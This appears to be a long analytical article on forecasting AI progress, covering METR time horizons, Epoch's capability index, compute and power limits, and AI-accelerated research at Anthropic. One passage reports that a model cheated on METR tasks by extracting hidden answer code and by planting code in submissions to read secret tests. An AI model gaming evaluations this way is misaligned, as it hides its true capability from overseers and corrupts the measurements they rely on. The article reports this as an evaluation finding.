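In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty term had made every model's fitted success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%.

The fitted curve for a strong model depends heavily on very easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The next table shows how other reasonable choices change the estimate for the same model.

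| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the length of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

These differences affect the estimated level of capability much more than the estimated pace. A doubling time of 89 days gives 8.6 doublings between the start of 2024 and the model's release in February 2026. Replacing the 12-hour figure with 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 of them, and the remaining 7.4 imply a doubling time of 103 days. If the same errors inflated the figures for other recent models, the true doubling time would be somewhat longer, but the correction would have to be far larger to bring it back to seven months.

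The suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The next month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

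- As failures, its normal rule, they give a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from GPT-5.6 Sol's other scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

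In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is slightly slower than doubling every 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

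### Epoch's index and a test on past data

The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it provides a partial check on METR's result. Ho and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of the scale could have forecast progress. They fitted a straight line to the scores available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low, and a forecast of a slowdown would have been further off. They had deliberately chosen the worst moment for a straight-line forecast, just before reasoning models arrived, and every record-setting model after that was a reasoning model.

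When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line with one bend, the best fit placed the bend in April 2024. The score rose by 0.352 a year before that date and 0.689 a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. On the present index, this is about 8 points a year and then 16. The increase fell just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration, and their method also produces many false alarms. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with data to December 2025 and found that growth had risen by about 90%, to 15 points a year.

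The bend comes five months before the first reasoning model, which seems to weaken the theory that such models caused the acceleration. The gap may be partly due to the kind of line being fitted. The line can bend but not jump, so if scores jump in September, the best fit starts to steepen earlier.

The pace has stayed nearly constant since then. The ECI rose from about 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year over the whole period and 16 a year since GPT-5. External estimates cited by Todd put Mythos at about 161, on the existing trend. Anthropic's version of the index, however, showed six months of progress in two months. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the public models alone can be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a further acceleration.

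### A lasting change or a single jump

If reasoning models had raised capability once without changing the pace of progress, the ECI would have jumped and then gone back to rising by about 8 points a year. Starting from o1's score, it would have reached about 156 by September 2026, 11 points below the actual figure.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when it compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts six months ahead came from one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen continuously predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate or rule out that the pace was still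 rising.

The faster pace could still be temporary. Like Kokotajlo, the early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers will soon be unable to expand reinforcement learning faster than their total compute. It forecast that the doubling time would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. Even after a return to the old pace, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

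This slowdown had not appeared on the ECI by September 2026 or on METR's chart by November. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. The measurements so far would look much the same whether reinforcement learning had permanently raised the pace or was still catching up with pretraining, just as early data can't distinguish an exponential from the start of an S-curve.

### Tasks that are easy to check

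All three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics problems. Programs can check the answers, so these problems are suitable for both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore have sped up progress on the tasks that researchers find easiest to measure.

Of Epoch's four measures, WeirdML is the main evidence for this. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. METR's tasks are more forgiving. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between them and real work, including that few limit resources or punish mistakes. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

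METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. Models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that models are weaker at work that needs judgement, but they could still be improving at it quickly. To measure how quickly, METR would need to repeat the same open-ended tests over several years. There is good evidence that progress has accelerated in programming and mathematics, but not yet enough to say whether it has also accelerated in work that is hard to check.

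### Success half the time and most of the time

The pace also depends on how often a model has to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six. One commenter under *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had grown quickly only until o3 and had then returned to its earlier rate of growth.

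Some of this gap probably comes from the fitting method. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that other reasonable curves could reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double some 80% horizons, enough to remove most or all of the unusual gap. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model, which means the two horizons always grow at the same rate.

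The 80% horizon grew again in 2026. Based on Anthropic's index, Todd expected it to be about six hours for Mythos. METR's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that but 2.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low to show reliable performance, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99% horizon well, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

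Data from real work suggest that the gap is not just an artifact of METR's curve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports how often OpenAI's agents finished its researchers' tasks without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives approximate horizons from these figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for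 Google.

The two 80% figures from this calculation are well outside the range of the data, so they could be fairly inaccurate. But they show how the same records can support both sides of the argument. Over seven months, agents became able to finish many more long tasks, while the length of task that someone could hand over with reasonable confidence hardly changed.

### Why many users noticed little

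Most people who thought AI had stalled were judging from everyday use. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report in The Information that improvements to OpenAI's models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Older models already give good enough answers to everyday questions, such as how old a president is or which film to watch, so better models have little room to improve, as on a saturated benchmark.

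Over the same year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The clearest gains were in coding agents, which most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never used. The gains also came in small steps. A company that improves by 15 ECI points a year and releases a model every four months adds five points with each release, whereas GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4.

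For nearly a year before GPT-5 launched, most ChatGPT users judged the pace of AI progress without trying a reasoning model, the kind of model responsible for most of that progress. A few days after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

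## What could slow progress before 2030: compute, money, power and data

Forecasters try to anticipate a slowdown by looking at what drives progress. Developers increase a model's effective compute by spending more on each training run, getting more computing for each dollar, and finding algorithms that need less computing for the same result. The table compares the logarithms of these three inputs' growth rates, using Epoch AI's figures for training cost and compute and one estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains, which is discussed below.

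| Input | Growth a year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5x | 44% |
| Computing per dollar | 1.4x | 12% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.5x | 44% |

Better chips contribute the least, so a slowdown in chip design alone would not matter much. Spending has the most obvious limit, because no company can multiply its budget by 3.5 every year for long. Spending also helps only if there are chips, electricity and training data to buy.

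### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, a training run at the end of the decade would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
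|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). At the time, all US data centres together used about 20 GW on average.

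The last constraint, sometimes called the latency wall, arises because a model trains on data in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Larger models take longer to process each batch and need more data. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one. Eventually a training run would take too long however many chips it used, though this limit is the most distant of the four.

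Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not try to determine whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the hardware. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue. According to that report, the most credible causes of a change are investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

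### Power and chips since 2024

Some of the 2024 estimates already look too low. The largest training run Epoch knew of then had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would have led to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. From there, growth of 3.3 times a year is enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the middle of 2030. Few public estimates exist for leading closed models released after Grok 4, so it is hard to say whether training runs are still ahead of the fourfold trend.

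Companies also plan to obtain power sooner than Epoch expected. Its central calculation was that AI data centres in the US would have 30 GW in 2030, with about a third going to the best-supplied company. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have more than 10 GW in 2027. If it succeeds, it will have as much power as Epoch expected the best-supplied company to have about three years later, though some of its planned sites are outside the US.

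The record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In September 2026, Epoch put the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. At that pace, the largest site would reach 5 GW, the top of Epoch's range for a single campus in 2030, in about September 2028.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, because newer chips do more with the same power. But in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that Colossus 2 would have the capacity of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 and that Meta's Hyperion site would have 3.7 million in January 2028. Between those dates the record would grow 2.2 times a year, compared with 3.3 times a year since 2024. Epoch still expects a return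 to the trend by early 2028. The biggest sites open at irregular intervals, so a year without a new record would be weak evidence that construction had slowed.

Electricity is fairly cheap compared with chips. Epoch calculated in 2024 that building new gas plants for a training run in 2030 would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Delays are a bigger problem than the cost. New transmission lines take about ten years in the US, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Developers therefore look for sites that already have large grid connections. Anthropic is using five sites totalling 1.43 GW for part of its expansion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Some of the companies developing those sites began as Bitcoin miners.

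Forecasts for 2030 still assume that developers can overcome these delays. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), another Epoch AI study, projected that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power (reported in PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). In a study with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW.

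Epoch correctly identified the two main limits on chip supply: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these two limited production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Manufacturers had increased output of high-bandwidth memory largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which became scarce and much more expensive from late 2025.

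Even so, chip production has grown faster than Epoch estimated it would need to. Epoch calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach 100 million by 2030. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about 13 million of them that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, they will add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, taking the total past 100 million.

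That 2.5-fold growth is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not strong enough to rule out chance. Demand has also outgrown supply, and the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### How much longer spending can grow

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for most of this construction from their profits. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

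Lenders have so far been willing to help fund AI infrastructure. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. About $35 billion of it pays for Google-designed chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

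Investors also lent $4.5 billion of this without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest. They accepted 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt, partly because it will be repaid first. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But executives of smaller cloud companies said on a panel reported by The Information that capital was now the main bottleneck. They were looking for capital, so they had an interest in saying this, but a company without Google's or Broadcom's backing may well find it harder to borrow.

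AI companies cannot spend all of their additional revenue on better models. They also have to buy more computing to serve each new customer, often before they know how many customers they will have (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). In spring 2026, Anthropic's paying customers were facing usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough computing.

The hardest limit to avoid is the world's total supply of AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. OpenAI could outpace the world because it used only 10% to 15% of the total, and the five best-supplied AI developers together probably used less than half. If two companies that together hold 20% keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's compute keeps tripling each year, they will hold 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about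 as fast as the world's supply.

Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year at that point. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Carey made the same argument in 2018 about a single training run rather than the whole industry.

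Compute would keep growing if spending stopped rising, but much more slowly. Suppose the capacity added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and then spending levels off while chips improve by 30% a year. If the old chips keep working, total capacity grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, down from 2.5 before spending levelled off.

### Training text

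Epoch estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the 15 trillion in the largest known training set. Under Hoffmann's rule that model size and data should grow in proportion, 30 times the data allows a model 30 times larger, which takes 900 times the compute to train. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would need all of that text in about five years.

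Companies are using text faster than the rule implies, because they often train a small model on extra data so that it costs less to run. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, although they were much smaller than the largest models of the time. Not all the text on the web is worth using. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains about 15% of the tokens its makers began with.

Epoch thought that images and video might triple the supply of training data, but was unsure how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also have models write their own training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where the developer can check a model's solutions and keep only those that pass. Epoch roughly estimated that generating data this way would double the compute needed for a training run, a delay of only six months if training compute grows fourfold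 a year.

Epoch left this kind of data out of its forecast because nobody had yet used it successfully at the largest scale. Developers have since greatly improved reasoning models by training each model on its own checked answers, so running out of text is much less of a worry in mathematics and programming. In subjects where no program can check the answer, developers still depend more on what people have written.

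### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the newer ways of using compute give poorer returns than pretraining did. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he found from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the model's score about half as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used to answer. Matching the gain from using 100 times as much compute to answer would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

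A model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. This inefficiency was a minor problem only while reinforcement learning used a small part of total training compute.

Ord believes that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model, so a model that writes ten times as much costs about ten times as much per task. Ord therefore expects growing compute to bring less progress than people had assumed from the earlier scaling laws.

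The cost of running a model falls quickly, which partly offsets the limits on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. At that pace, after 18 months the world could run the same number of tasks with ten times as much reasoning for each. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's successful reasoning, so that it reaches the answer in fewer steps.

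But the number of tasks is not constant, and Epoch also found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The cost of any one ability may soon fall, as Epoch's figures suggest, while the newest abilities stay expensive because developers keep using longer reasoning to reach them. If so, Ord's argument is better evidence that few people will at first be able to afford the best results than that progress will stop.

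### How much a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

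dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate for algorithms proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so algorithms eventually grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

Suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *γ*%, and that training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*. The growth rate of the horizon is then

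γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant too. The growth rate of the horizon is then a fixed multiple of *g*, the growth rate of compute, and halving *g* halves it. For example, a developer that needs five doublings of the horizon at four months each would reach its goal in 20 months. If compute grew half as fast, each doubling would take eight months and the developer would need 40.

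A slowdown delays distant goals more than near ones, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The next table assumes that compute growth halves two years from now.

| Doublings needed | Time with no slowdown | Time with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 20 months | None |
| 10 | 40 months | 56 months | 16 months |
| 15 | 60 months | 96 months | 36 months |

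Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its computing costs, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and so needs more doublings after the slowdown.

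One part of the model was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted the relation between compute and time horizon well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how each model balanced size and data). The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

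This support is limited because most of the horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks, and Llama's were measured with less care than METR normally takes. The line also flattened slightly for the largest models. If the flattening is real, slower compute growth would delay a one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

The model also does not easily explain recent progress. If time horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, their growth could not have sped up since 2024 unless training compute had also grown faster. Reasoning models may have brought a large one-time gain in algorithms, after which the old relation will return, or the model may leave out something important. Either way, the model is stronger evidence that a compute slowdown would matter than it is for the date of any particular milestone.

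The model also rests on the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms. This rules out self-sustaining software progress, because AI systems that did the work of researchers could not speed up progress without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, and a company could increase a workforce of AI systems much faster.

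Under this model, progress would fall below its current pace if spending stopped growing. If fourfold annual growth in compute corresponds to a four-month doubling time, then annual growth of 1.8, 1.6 or 1.5 times would lengthen the doubling time to about 10, 12 or 14 months, respectively.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues infer from METR's data that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, but their 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37. Ho and colleagues' central figures imply a factor of nearly six a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models between 2012 and 2023, or at most 1.5 times a year.

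Part of the disagreement is about scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with the amount of compute. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold over the same years, or 2.2-fold a year. Much of the measured improvement in algorithms may therefore appear only because developers also build larger models, and would shrink if they stopped doing so.

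The efficiency estimate matters most if compute growth slows while algorithms keep improving at their old rate. In the following table, compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of 2.2.

| Efficiency growth a year | Pace left if algorithms are unaffected | Pace left if algorithms slow equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 65% | 50% |
| 3.5x | 72% | 50% |
| 6x | 76% | 50% |

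If finding better algorithms requires large experiments, a shortage of compute slows progress twice, and a high estimate of efficiency growth is no protection.

Research staff and experimental compute have grown together for years, so past data can't easily separate their effects on AI progress. AI companies behave as if experiments matter, and most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to them, but a company with plenty of chips would run many experiments even if it could have found the same ideas with fewer. A company could test how much experimental compute matters by giving some of its research teams much less than others and comparing what they discover.

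## 2026: AI-assisted research and deliberate slowing

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that AI companies find better algorithms only by running more experiments. In 2026 those companies also relied increasingly on their own models to write code, propose experiments and analyse results. This creates a feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Many technologies help engineers build better versions of the same technology without setting off runaway progress, so the effect on the pace of AI progress depends on how strong the loop is.

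### When the loop sustains itself

When researchers make algorithms more efficient, the next improvement becomes harder to find, but the AI systems that help find it get better. Suppose a company's chips and staff stay the same, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, all the doublings take equally long. The table shows what happens if each doubling speeds up research by less or more than this.

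| Research speed multiplies by | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

In the top row, AI makes research 50% faster each time, yet progress slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the bottom row a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds more people or chips. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still slow down, as in the top row, if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

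The bottom row can't continue for ever either. Its doublings all fit into 60 months however many there are, so efficiency would become infinite after five years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth requires the time per loop to shrink towards zero, whereas training and testing a new model takes weeks or months. Burtsev (2026) calculates the limit this sets in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides the loop's gain by the growth in difficulty to get a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is 1.25 and a new model takes six months to develop, an extra gain can grow by at most 25% every six months, however quickly researchers work.

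A loop with a reproduction number below 1 can still raise the pace considerably while the numbers of chips and staff keep growing. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so the loop eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress without sustaining itself. If each gain leads to another 80% as large, the pace rises fivefold. Burtsev therefore warns against inferring self-sustaining growth from rapid progress. Self-sustaining growth can also go unnoticed at first, because a loop that has just passed the threshold of 1 grows slowly.

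### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of this loop comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to passages quoted in thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

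METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider because it is a judgement about capability itself, which the index measures imperfectly, while the interval covers only the uncertainty in estimating the growth rate from the scores.

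Anthropic's own estimates in the preceding weeks were lower than a doubling. It estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Because the estimates cover different models, they don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

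METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple additive split, if the pace doubled, AI would account for an 80% rise and other causes for a 20% rise. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

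Ruling out compute makes the result more surprising. In the earlier breakdown of effective compute, algorithms contributed 44% of the growth and compute 56%. If compute grew no faster than before, the total could double only if algorithms' contribution rose from 44% to 144% of the old total pace, a more than threefold increase. The calculation is rough, because the breakdown is for the industry rather than Anthropic and "algorithms" here has to include better training data. But it shows why METR would have considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand. METR's report, as translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions both diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute.

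Even a threefold rise would not show that the loop sustains itself, because a loop in which each gain leads to another only 70% as large would eventually produce the same rise.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, chips or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

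### Weaknesses of the evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Full publication would not have settled the matter, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the evidence is still hard to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome a report that its models were improving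 twice as fast. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

The size of the acceleration depends on the earlier pace, which METR thinks may have been unusually slow at Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 25% above the one METR used, the acceleration on the index falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) also reports METR's warning that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade, a doubt that also applies to the public measures.

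METR also gives reasons its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could add to the acceleration, and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

Anthropic's pace isn't necessarily the industry's. A company can speed up partly by adopting ideas that others found first, while the others may slow down. But Burtsev shows that looking at one company can hide a self-sustaining loop. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company has a self-sustaining loop alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1, above the threshold of 1 needed for one.

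Observers disagreed about how surprising the report was. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but Mowshowitz was not surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration." McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under that policy.

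### What staff report and what trials find

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

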